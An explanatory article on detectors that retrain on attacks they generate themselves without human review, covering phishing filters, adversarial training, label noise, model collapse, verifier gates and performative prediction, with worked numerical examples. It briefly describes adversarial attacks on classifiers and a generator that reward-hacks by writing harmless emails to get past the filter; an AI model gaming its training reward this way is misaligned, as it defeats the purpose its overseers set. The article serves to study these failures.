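# Detectors that retrain on attacks they generate themselves, without human review

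## How a detector comes to train on attacks of its own making

A detector is a computer model that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless, or into genuine and fake. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners, tools for spotting forged images, and classifiers that screen what people type into chatbots. Engineers train a modern detector on examples instead of writing its sorting rules by hand. They label each example ("phishing" or "not phishing") and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The quality of the detector is limited by the quality of the examples and labels, which traditionally came from people.

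Some detectors now train partly on attacks generated by themselves or by a partner model trained alongside them. This is called self-adversarial training, and the part of the system that produces the attacks is called the generator. For example, in *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) started a detector of unsupported claims and a generator of such claims from the same base model. The cycle of generating, labelling, filtering, retraining and releasing can run without anyone checking the data or the update.

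### Why builders automate

A convenient example is phishing, in which a message poses as a trusted party to get its reader to do something harmful. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, break the typical message into an invented situation (a suspended account), a request (verify it), pressure (within thirty minutes) and something to act on, usually a link. Older filters could rely on bad spelling and clumsy formatting. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write phishing emails without those flaws, and *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that conventional filters often fail on them.

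Attackers can also target the detector itself. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes the standard illustration, in which a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too faint for a person to see. In text, the attacker swaps or deletes words. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve their goal. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data.

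People cannot label attacks as fast as attackers change them. The clearest figures are old and concern web pages, not emails. *Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010) describes the classifier that Google had used since November 2008 to maintain its phishing blacklist, which Firefox, Chrome and Safari consulted. The classifier processed millions of pages a day. Most phishing pages of that period stayed online for less than a day, but at PhishTank, where users verify suspected pages by hand, the median review time was over ten hours in March 2009 and over fifty in June.

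Whether a detector can do without that human check depends heavily on its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that it flags. About 1.1% of the pages in Google's data were phishing, so 100,000 pages would include about 1,100 phishing pages and 98,900 harmless ones. A detector that catches 90% of the phishing and has a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 990 phishing pages and 99 harmless ones. At 3%, the rate that Whittaker and colleagues cite for an earlier research system, it would flag almost 3,000 harmless pages, and three in four of its flags would be mistakes.

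A defender who retrains on past attacks, however quickly, is still behind the attackers, which is the argument for generating future attacks in advance. *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025) simulated phishing messages that evolved over many rounds until they got around what their targets knew about phishing, and it calls for defences that evolve along with them. But the targets were simulated too, and tests on human participants were still to come.

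### The loop in five steps

Suppose a company wants its phishing filter to improve overnight without staff. The system first generates attacks by having a language model rewrite known phishing emails or compose similar ones. *PEEK* (2024) describes a research pipeline of this kind, in which patterns extracted from one round's emails guide the next round. A person reading the output would ask whether criminals send anything like it, and whether later emails still differ from earlier ones.

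Next the system must *label* the emails it has generated. The simplest way is to mark them all "phishing" because the generator was instructed to write phishing emails. This is a self-generated label, or pseudo-label, which comes from the system rather than from a person or an outside check. A reviewer would read each email to check that the label is right. If the rewriting has removed the link and the request for a password, the email may now be a harmless note about an account, which makes "phishing" the wrong label.

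The *filter* step is supposed to catch such cases. It consists of one or more gates, automatic checks that decide whether an example may enter training. In *PEEK*, only emails that an automatic phishing analyser identifies as phishing go forward. A gate like this can wrongly admit an example, and it can also reject a new kind of attack because it does not recognise it. A careful reviewer would therefore also check the rejected examples.

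Even with correct labels, a detector can learn the wrong thing. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), which concerns detectors of AI-written text, notes that if the rewriting tends to introduce invented facts, a detector may learn to recognise those facts instead of the style of machine writing. To check for this, another language model scored the rewritten abstracts for added and missing information.

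The system then *retrains* the filter on the surviving emails. A prudent design mixes in anchor data, which are real examples with trusted labels that the loop cannot change. A human reviewer would notice at this point if one kind of example dominated the training data. Google's system had an automatic safeguard against this, a cap of 150 addresses per web domain per week. One phishing campaign still supplied about 51,000 of the roughly 104,000 phishing pages in a three-month training set, because it had spread identical pages over hundreds of domains. Anyone scrolling through the pages would have seen the same fake bank repeatedly.

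Finally, the system *releases* the new version, usually after another check. Google's classifier retrained daily, and a new model went live if it exceeded 90% on both precision (the share of flagged pages that are phishing) and recall (the share of phishing pages that it flags). But the labels for both training and this test came from Google's own published blacklist, so the test did not penalize a model for reproducing the blacklist's mistakes. A person approving the update could have tried it on messages of known origin and checked which ordinary ones it had begun to block.

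### The objective, and the assumption inside it

The mathematics of adversarial training fits on one line. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the general form, which for a training set of $n$ examples becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i)$$

In the formula, the subscript $i$ numbers the examples, each of which has an input $x$ and a label $y$. The attacker may add any alteration $\delta$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$; for images, that often means changing each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer departs from $y$, so the inner "max" is the loss under the most damaging permitted alteration. Dividing the sum by $n$ gives the average of these worst-case losses over all the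 examples. The outer "min" means that training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make this average as small as possible, with the aim that the model answers correctly even when each example is altered in the worst permitted way.

A program approximates the solution to the inner problem by taking many small steps in the direction that raises the loss, returning to the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it leaves it. The model then trains on whatever the program finds. If the loss were small for every alteration in $\mathcal{S}$, no permitted attack would succeed, but attacks outside $\mathcal{S}$ still could.

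Keeping the label $y$ when the input changes to $x+\delta$ assumes that the true label stays the same. As *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) makes explicit, this assumption is part of the usual definition of an adversarial example, in which the alteration changes only the model's answer. What has to stay the same differs by field. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) notes that an altered image should look like the original, whereas an altered piece of malware should still do the same damage.

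The assumption can fail even for images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered images slightly, within the range that certain models provably withstood, and changed what human labellers said the images showed. The models still gave their original answers, as they had been trained to, and those answers were now wrong.

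Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, studied how copying labels from original images to attacked ones introduces wrong labels into the training set. If an attack makes a group of clear images slightly ambiguous, so that the original label is right for 90% of them, copying that label to all of them makes about 10% of the labels wrong. They proved a minimum for the share of wrong labels under certain mathematical conditions, and concluded that the problem worsens with larger alterations and with originals that were already ambiguous. They also trained an ordinary image classifier on a fixed set of attacked images with copied labels. After a while, further training made it worse on unseen images, which did not happen when they added random noise, even very strong noise. That fits their explanation, though they did not count the wrong labels in this experiment.

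In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) attacked detectors of false claims and other misinformation by replacing or deleting words. People who read a sample of the altered texts from the fact-checking task judged that 7% kept their original meaning, 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of the sample came from attacks on one model, and for that model and task an automatic measure had scored similarity of meaning at 0.84 out of 1. A gate that relied on such a score could have let most of these texts through.

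Other methods do much better. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), where a language model writes the altered sentences, four human evaluators judged whether texts were sensitive or toxic. They were right on 82% of the altered texts and 84% of the originals in one dataset, and on 94% and 97% in another. Four evaluators is a small sample, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that whether the assumption holds depends on the generator.

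Whether a generated attack is labelled correctly also depends on what the label means. A picture that the system has just tampered with is correctly labelled "tampered" whatever it now shows. A text written by a machine stays machine-written however human it sounds, so detectors such as the one in *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) avoid this particular error. But "phishing", "toxic" and "false" describe content, which rewriting can change, so a rewritten example may no longer fit its label.

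### Three designs

In the simplest design, the detector perturbs its own inputs. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper trained detectors of tampered images this way in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024). For each batch of clean images, the program computed alterations meant to fool both an image classifier and the detector protecting it, labelled the altered images "adversarial", added them to the clean batch and updated the detector. The training objective is the min-max formula above, with the fixed label "adversarial" in place of $y$. The experiments with image classifiers are relevant to this design.

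A separate generator trained against the detector can produce a wider range of attacks. Training rewards the generator for each email that gets past the filter, which makes it more likely to write such emails. This setup resembles a generative adversarial network, a 2014 design in which one model produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, except that here the detector is the intended product. It also allows reward hacking, which means getting a high training score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A generator rewarded for every supposed phishing email that the filter lets through can score highly by writing harmless emails. Experiments with language-model detectors test this design most directly. Go programs that learn by playing against themselves and image generators retrained on their own pictures are parallel cases, but neither is a detector.

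In the remaining design, the detector labels incoming data and retrains on those labels, as Google's phishing classifier largely did. This isn't strictly self-adversarial training, because the detector doesn't generate attacks, but relying on its own labels raises the same difficulty even though the inputs are real. The main evidence on this design comes from replaying years of collected samples through malware detectors.

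### Four kinds of failure

Concept drift is a change in real-world data that makes a trained detector out of date. For example, a filter trained on misspelled phishing emails goes out of date when attackers start writing fluent, well-spelled ones.

Self-induced drift is a change in the detector's decisions caused by its own training data. For example, a phishing filter might wrongly flag one bank's genuine newsletter. The newsletter then enters the training set as phishing, and the next version flags similar newsletters from other banks, although no bank has changed its mail. Self-poisoning is the decline that results when errors become labels for the next round and produce more errors. Whittaker and colleagues noted this risk of "feedback loops" in their own system. Testing successive versions on the same trusted messages helps to distinguish self-induced drift from drift caused by changes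 in the world, because the test messages stay the same.

A detector is brittle if it performs well on the attacks its loop produces but fails on others. The adversarially trained model tested by Fazla and colleagues behaved roughly this way, although it did not generate its own training attacks. An older attack that changes individual characters fooled it in 17% to 46% of cases, depending on the task, and the new word-level attack fooled it in 87% to 100%. The second range probably overstates the attack's success, because many of the altered texts no longer meant the same thing. Because results can vary so much with the source of the attack, Chen and colleagues want phishing defences tested across several language models and several ways of manipulating them.

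Collapse is the end state in which the generated data lose their variety or correctness and performance falls sharply. For example, an image generator trained on all ten handwritten digits may end up drawing only zeros. Similarly, a generator that produces training data for a phishing filter could end up writing only one fake parcel notice, and after enough rounds the filter would recognise little else.

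### How much oversight is missing

"No human oversight" can mean that nobody reads the training examples, nobody approves the update, or nobody monitors the detector afterwards. A system can lack one of these checks and still have others. In Google's system, people reviewed less than 1% of the input, and a new model went live once it had passed its automatic test. But staff read error reports from users, partly to break feedback loops, and checked popular pages by hand before blocking them.

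*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems in general, uses a coarser scale with three levels. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, the system produces its own training signal while people audit the outcome and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements alone. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers surveyed describe systems that fall short of a closed loop. Google's classifier doesn't fit neatly into any of the three levels, since people audited some outcomes but did not approve each release.

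Monitoring is the hardest of the three to replace because it relies on someone outside the system noticing a mistake. The owner of a wrongly blocked website can complain, but if a filter silently deletes a genuine email, the recipient may never learn that it existed. The detector can then train on that email in the next round as a confirmed case of phishing.

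## What theory predicts for repeated retraining on self-made data

Theorems about retraining usually cover one part of the loop at a time, in models far simpler than a working detector. They can show that a failure is possible, or that it is impossible under certain conditions, but not how often it happens in practice.

### A detector that labels its own inputs

A hypothetical detector gives each message a single suspicion score. Its training set holds three harmless messages, which score 1, 2 and 3, and three malicious ones, which score 7, 8 and 9. The training rule puts the threshold halfway between the two class averages, 2 and 8, so the threshold is 5. The detector flags every message that scores 5 or more, and so classifies all six training messages correctly.

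Now the attackers rewrite their messages to score lower, while the harmless messages stay the same. The detector, not a person, labels the new batch using the current threshold, calculates the two averages from those labels, and moves the threshold to the new midpoint.

If the attacks now score 4, 5 and 6, the old threshold catches two of them and labels the 4 harmless. The averages become 2.5 and 5.5, which gives a new threshold of 4. That catches all three attacks, so the detector has corrected its own mistake without help. The next round, with every label now correct, lowers the threshold to 3.5, where it stays.

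If the attacks score 3, 4 and 5, the detector flags only the 5. The unflagged scores average 2.6 and the flagged score is 5, so the threshold drops to their midpoint, 3.8. In the next round the detector flags the 4 and the 5, the averages become 2.25 and 4.5, and the threshold drops to 3.375. After that no label changes, so the threshold stays at 3.375 and the detector keeps missing the attack that scores 3. Retraining still helps, because the detector now misses one of the three attacks instead of the two it would have missed at the original threshold.

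If the attacks score 2, 3 and 4, none of them reaches the threshold of 5. The detector labels everything harmless, so the malicious class is empty and has no average. A program that then keeps its old threshold will miss every attack, and its logs will look as if the attacks had stopped.

The table compares these outcomes with what the same training rule would do if a reviewer supplied the true labels.

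| New attack scores | Final threshold, own labels | Attacks caught | Threshold, true labels | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3 of 3 | 3.5 | 3 of 3 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3.375 | 2 of 3 | 3 | 3 of 3, plus one harmless message flagged |
| 2, 3, 4 | none can be computed | 0 of 3 | 2.5 | 2 of 3, plus one harmless message flagged |

The speed of the change also matters. Suppose the attackers lower their scores one point at a time until they reach 4, 5 and 6, and the detector retrains after each step. The threshold falls from 5 to 4.5, 4 and then 3.5, without any wrong labels. If the attackers continue at the same pace to 2, 3 and 4, the detector still catches one attack in three, whereas it caught none after the sudden jump.

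Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version of this. They studied linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of an input's features with a threshold. Their proof assumes that at every stage some such classifier can separate nearly all the data with a margin, meaning a minimum distance $m$ between the data and the dividing line. It also assumes that the proportions of the two classes stay the same, and that from one round to the next no example needs to move farther than a distance $\rho$, which is smaller than $m$. Under those conditions, one round of retraining on self-generated labels multiplies the classifier's loss by at most

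$$\frac{2}{1-\rho/m}$$

and adds two further terms, one for the error that even the best linear classifier would make and one that shrinks as the amount of unlabelled data grows. The loss here runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes examples that fall inside the margin as well as examples on the wrong side of the line.

If the classes separate perfectly, the data are unlimited and the starting loss is zero, the multiplier has no effect and the classifier stays perfect. Otherwise the guarantee weakens quickly, because the multiplier is at least 2. Kumar and colleagues constructed a sequence of small shifts in which the loss grows exponentially even with unlimited data, which shows that the pessimistic guarantee isn't just a weakness of their proof. By their formula, a starting loss of 1% can reach at least 32% after twelve rounds.

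That is a worst case, and results on ordinary data can be much better. The same team trained a classifier to label high-school portraits by gender, using photographs from 1905 to 1935, and tested it on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Without adaptation it was right 75% of the time. Retraining on its own labels for the late photographs raised this to 77%, and retraining step by step through the years in between raised it to 84%. The gain depended on regularization, a limit or penalty that keeps the model's parameters small. Removing it lowered accuracy from 84% to 77%, and from 88% to 46% in a similar test on gradually rotated handwritten digits. The labels a classifier has just produced already match its decisions, so training on them doesn't change those decisions unless something else, such as regularization, alters the parameters.

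Under the assumptions Kumar and colleagues make, a small shift is sufficient for safety, but the example suggests it isn't always necessary, although its midpoint rule differs from the training method they analysed. The margin was two points, the distance from the original threshold to the nearest messages. The detector still recovered when the attacks moved three points, from 7, 8, 9 to 4, 5, 6. When the attacks moved to 3, 4, 5, a harmless message and a malicious one had the same score, so no threshold could have separated the classes perfectly.

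For a security system, the doubtful assumption is that the data move only a limited distance. Portrait styles change slowly, but an attacker can switch to a very different kind of message overnight. Class proportions also jump whenever a large campaign starts or ends. Self-poisoning can also make the detector flag too much. If the original data had included a harmless newsletter that scored 5, its wrong label would lower the threshold from 5 to 4.625, and the detector would start flagging harmless messages that score 4.7. The replays of malware detectors on years of real samples, covered later, test how serious self-poisoning becomes.

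### A generator that learns from its own output

In the threshold example, the messages came from outside the system. When a generator supplies them, the system can also lose variety, and a bell curve is enough to show how.

Suppose that one property of the generated emails, such as their length, follows a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The variance measures how widely the lengths spread. In each round a program draws $n$ emails from the current curve, fits a new curve to that sample and throws the old one away. It fits by maximum likelihood, which means that it picks the mean and variance under which the sample would have been most probable. For a Gaussian these are the sample's average $\bar{x}$ and the average squared distance from it:

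$$\hat{\sigma}^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

This estimate comes out slightly too small on average, because $\bar{x}$ sits in the middle of the sample, closer to it than the true mean usually does. The exact relation is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2+n(\bar{x}-\mu)^2$$

The left side has an expected value of $n\sigma^2$. The last term has an expected value of $\sigma^2$, since the average of $n$ draws has variance $\sigma^2/n$. That leaves $(n-1)\sigma^2$ for the remaining sum, and dividing by $n$ gives

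$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\sigma}^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

With 100 emails per round, the generator's expected variance falls by 1% each round. After 100 rounds, it is $0.99^{100}$ of the original variance, or about 37%.

That figure is an average, pulled up by a few runs that happen to keep a large variance. In the median run, only about 13% of the variance remains. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, the textbook correction, keeps the average at 100% but leaves the median run with roughly 36%. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proved that in such simplified settings collapse happens with probability one unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the system retains earlier data.

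The mean also shifts by a small random step each round, and nothing pulls it back. Its expected squared distance from the starting point equals the variance lost, which after 100 rounds is 63% of the original variance. By then the curve has become narrow, and its mean has moved about 0.8 of an original standard deviation, measured as a root mean square. In the phishing case, the emails would have become more alike and less like the real phishing that the generator started from.

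This calculation covers only the generator. A detector trained on the generator's output would see fewer kinds of attack each round, which would probably make it brittle, but the calculation doesn't show how much accuracy it would lose. The calculation also assumes plain sampling. Rewarding the generator for getting past the detector changes which attacks it produces, so their variety can shrink faster or more slowly than calculated.

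### Keeping the original data

The simplest reply to the collapse result is to stop throwing data away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two policies in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. In each round the latest model generates $T$ new answers, with random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added. Under the first policy the new answers replace the old data, and earlier work had already found the expected test error after $n$ rounds:

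$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

Under the other, the new answers join the original data and everything generated since. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that the error is then

$$E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

The sum in brackets never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, replacing the data each round multiplies the original error by 100, while accumulating it multiplies the error by 1.63. The terms in the sum are squared because the batch added in round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the training set at that point, so its noise shifts the fitted model by $1/i$ as much, and the squared error by $1/i^2$ as much.

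Accumulation helps because it keeps the older data, not only because it makes the training set bigger. The team also considered a training set that grows at the same rate but consists entirely of the latest model's output. With that set, the error rises much more slowly than under plain replacement, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, but it still rises without limit.

Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. Small language models trained on children's stories got worse with each round when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but held steady or improved when the stories accumulated. A model that generates the shapes of molecules behaved similarly. Accumulating data only partly protected a generator of face images. Its error still rose slowly, and although the faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, details like glasses and accessories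 disappeared. They also mention an earlier experiment, with another architecture and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell fast even though data accumulated.

For a detector, the retained originals are the anchor data, so this result is the best theoretical argument for having some. But the proof relies on errors being random, so that they average out over many examples. A detector's labelling errors are often systematic, such as always missing the same kind of attack, and adding more examples does not average these out.

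Anchor data can also hold a detector back when conditions change. The threshold detector shows this if every training set keeps the six original messages with their true labels. When the attacks move to 4, 5 and 6, the threshold settles at about 4.64 and the detector misses the 4, which it had learned to catch without anchor data. When they move to 3, 4 and 5, the threshold settles at 4.81 and the detector catches one attack instead of two. When they move to 2, 3 and 4, the detector still catches none of them, but the malicious class no longer disappears. The threshold stays near 5.17, so the detector would flag the old attacks if they came back. Old anchor data thus protect against collapse but limit adaptation somewhat, and only newly labelled examples could remove that limit.

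### Filtering with a verifier

Another approach is to reject bad examples before they enter training. Researchers call whatever does this a verifier, which may be a person, a stronger model or an automatic test.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyzed how such a gate affects repeated retraining, again for linear regression. Their verifier has its own, possibly wrong, estimate of the true parameters. It accepts a generated example if the answer is close enough to the estimate's prediction, and returns only yes or no. The verifier's bias is the distance between its estimate and the true parameters.

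In the short run, filtering generated examples through the verifier can make the model better than it was on real data alone. A model fitted to a small sample has large random errors, and the verifier removes the generated examples that reflect the worst of them. But the remaining examples are biased towards the verifier's estimate. One round of filtering and retraining therefore helps when this bias is small and enough examples remain, and does harm when the bias is large.

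The exchange stops being worthwhile over many rounds. Yi and colleagues proved that, as the number of accepted examples per round grows, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. Stricter filtering makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

In an invented example, the true value of a parameter is 10, the model starts at 8 and the verifier's estimate is 11. If there is no random noise and each round closes half the remaining distance to the verifier's estimate, the model moves to 9.5, then 10.25, 10.63, 10.81 and on towards 11. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then climbs towards 1. Retraining should have stopped after the second round, but no one could have known that without a measurement of the true value from outside the loop.

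The team then tried the method on a generator of handwritten digits, not a detector. The generator began with only 500 real images, and a verifier trained to tell real digits from generated ones kept the most realistic 10% of the generated images for each digit. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, quality rose quickly and levelled off after about 40 rounds, not far below that of a generator trained directly on all 60,000. Verifiers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and some led to an early plateau or a decline. Without a verifier, the images degenerated. The loop's gains here came largely from the information in the verifier's 60,000 real images, which reached the generator through the verifier's decisions to keep or reject each generated image.

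The theorem assumes a fixed verifier outside the training loop, so it doesn't cover a detector that filters its own training data or uses a model that retrains along with it as the filter. Such a filter brings in no outside knowledge, and its bias can change from round to round. A later section describes experiments with language-model detectors that test several kinds of filter.

Making an unbiased gate stricter can raise the final error, particularly when retraining updates only some of the model's parameters. Sheen and Zhou (2026) found this in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, which studies a gate that has access to the true answer and accepts any example within a chosen distance of it. A stricter gate accepts fewer examples, and those it accepts can be less varied. When the generator adds little randomness, they also tend to be examples the model already handled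 well, so retraining on them adds little. A moderate amount of randomness in the generator can therefore improve the result. If the distance limit is tight enough relative to that randomness and retraining updates all parameters, the model's initial error shrinks by a constant factor each round.

A phishing filter cannot have a perfect gate, because a program that always knew the true label would already be a perfect detector. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose training the gate to select examples that pull the model back towards a reference estimate. They prove that the error dies out if the trained gate has this effect. However, the reference comes from examples that people or a machine labelled as good at the start, and a machine did the labelling in their experiments. Any mistakes in those labels would become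 part of the reference.

### Data that react to the detector

Attackers often change tactics in response to the detector. If a filter starts blocking links, phishers try attachments, so the filter changes the data it collects for its next round of training.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a theory for this situation. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, for example, which makes default more likely. In their notation, $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that appears once the model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. Repeated retraining is then the rule

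$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

where $z$ is an example and $\ell$ the loss. In words, the next model is the one with the lowest average loss on the data that the current model has brought about. If retraining returns the model that is already in use, that model is called performatively stable.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

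$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The loss must be a bowl-shaped function of the parameters, with curvature of at least $\gamma$. The constant $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the distance.

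If any part of the condition fails, there are cases in which retraining never settles. In the simplest case, a model outputs a single number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 when that number is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining on the latest data moves the model back and forth between 0 and 1 forever. A filter can get into the same pattern. If it is retrained only on this month's phishing, which uses attachments, it stops catching phishing that uses links, and next month the phishers return to links.

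*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such abrupt reactions are common wherever someone uses a threshold to turn a prediction into a decision. Detectors work this way. An attacker has reason to change a message that scores just above the threshold but not one that scores just below it, so a tiny change in the model can produce a large change in the data. This makes it hard to assume the smooth reactions that the convergence theorem requires.

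### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Even if retraining converges, the model may not be good. The engineers would know only that new versions no longer differ from old ones and that the loss on fresh data is as low as retraining can make it.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, gave an example in which it is the worst model possible. With convenient numbers, their example has a single parameter $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, a loss of $-\theta z+\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, and data that react to the model according to $z=0.75\,\theta$. For any fixed $z$ the best choice is $\theta=z$, so each round of retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75 and the model glides towards zero. All the conditions for convergence hold. Now substitute the reaction into the loss to see what each model would really cost once the data have responded:

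$$-0.75\,\theta^2+0.5\,\theta^2=-0.25\,\theta^2$$

The loss is zero at $\theta=0$ and negative everywhere else, so retraining has converged smoothly on the one model with the highest loss. It failed because each round treated the data as fixed, without accounting for how the next model would change them.

Perdomo and colleagues had proved that stable models lie close to the best ones under certain conditions, and the two results are compatible. Their theorem bounds the distance between them by an amount that depends on the strength of the reaction and on how sharply the loss changes with the data. In the example above, the bound is 1.5 and the actual distance is only 1, so the guarantee is true but useless. It can be informative when the reaction is weak.

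Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to a person in an echo chamber, who hears only opinions that agree with their own. The threshold of 3.375 in the earlier example is stable in the same sense. The detector's decisions always match its own labels, yet it misses a third of the attacks. This case is worse than the ones in the theory, which assumes that the true outcome eventually becomes known, as when a bank learns whether a borrower repaid. When a filter trains on its own labels, nothing in its training data shows whether a blocked message was really phishing.

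Often the true label becomes known for only some examples. A bank, for instance, doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining on the observed outcomes alone can send the process in the wrong direction and undermine the guarantee of convergence. They propose training for the worst case within a known range for the probability of a positive label, which keeps the model within a limited distance of the true stable point. The operator of a mail filter could estimate that range by checking a random sample of blocked messages, which would bring back a small amount of human review.

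A more hopeful result concerns strong feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the outcome depends partly on the model's prediction $f(x)$ and partly on a signal $s(x)$ that the model cannot influence. His example is a video platform. How long people watch a video depends on its quality, and also on how prominently the platform displays it, which depends on the predicted watch time. If $a$ is the strength of the signal, $b$ the strength of the feedback and $\lambda$ a penalty on large predictions, one round of retraining gives

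$$f_{t+1}(x)=\frac{a\,s(x)+b\,f_t(x)}{1+\lambda}$$

With a weak signal, $a=0.1$, and strong feedback, $b=2$, the predictions roughly double each round and grow without limit if there is no penalty. With $\lambda=3$, the influence of earlier predictions halves each round, and the predictions settle at $0.05\,s(x)$. These values are far too small, but they rank the videos correctly, even though the feedback is twenty times stronger than the signal.

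The correct ranking depends on feedback being equally strong for every input. For example, with $\lambda$ still at 3, the formula gives a final prediction of 0.025 for an item with a signal of 0.1 and no feedback, but 0.06 for an item with a signal of 0.06 and feedback of 3, which reverses their order. Attackers who react to a filter only where it catches them would produce such uneven feedback.

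When all the labels are self-generated, there is no outside signal, so $a=0$ in the formula, and the "outcome" is the model's own prediction, so $b=1$. Each round of retraining then returns the same model, unless there is a penalty, in which case the predictions shrink towards zero. Converting each score into a firm yes or no before retraining, as the proof by Kumar and colleagues requires, prevents the shrinking but adds no new information about which answers are right. Such a detector can learn only from the structure of the incoming data, such as the gap between two clusters of scores.

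### Two models that train against each other

Performative prediction models the attackers' reaction as a fixed rule. In self-adversarial training, the opponent is another model that keeps learning, and even very simple games of this kind can fail to converge.

Let the detector control a number $x$ and the generator a number $y$. The detector tries to make the product

$$f(x,y)=xy$$

as small as possible, while the generator tries to make it as large as possible. Neither has a reason to move if both numbers are zero, so (0, 0) is the equilibrium. Both players learn by gradient steps, which means that each repeatedly moves its own number a little in the direction that helps it most at that moment. The slope of $xy$ with respect to $x$ is $y$, and with respect to $y$ it is $x$. With step size $\eta$, one simultaneous move is

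$$x'=x-\eta y,\qquad y'=y+\eta x$$

To see whether the players approach the equilibrium, compute the squared distance from it after the move:

$$x'^2+y'^2=x^2-2\eta xy+\eta^2y^2+y^2+2\eta xy+\eta^2x^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

The cross terms cancel, so unless the players start at the equilibrium, they spiral farther away from it at every step. With a step size of 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step and doubles in about 70 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but never reverse it. If the players take turns, with the generator responding to the detector's latest move, the path stays bounded for small steps but keeps circling.

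Large jumps do not help either. If each number must lie between $-1$ and $1$ and each player always makes its best reply to the other's last move, both numbers keep flipping between $-1$ and $1$. Perdomo and colleagues use almost the same formula as one example of retraining that never converges.

The players in the $xy$ game spiral outwards because the game has no curvature. Adding a penalty on large values for each player changes the function to $xy+\tfrac{c}{2}x^2-\tfrac{c}{2}y^2$ and the factor $1+\eta^2$ to $(1-\eta c)^2+\eta^2$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $c=0.1$, the factor is 0.9901, just below 1, so the players spiral inwards. Real detectors and generators have millions of parameters and complicated losses, so the $xy$ game is no guide to whether a particular pair will move towards the solution or away from it. It does prove that two models can both follow a sensible learning rule and still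 move steadily away from the solution. The min-max formula for adversarial training makes a more demanding assumption, that the attacker finds the worst attack afresh for each version of the detector.

Rock-paper-scissors shows a related problem with larger changes in strategy. If two players each train only against the other's latest strategy, one answers rock with paper, the other answers paper with scissors, the first answers scissors with rock, and the cycle repeats. Each new strategy beats the one it trained against, so a chart of wins would look like steady progress even though no strategy is better overall than the ones before it.

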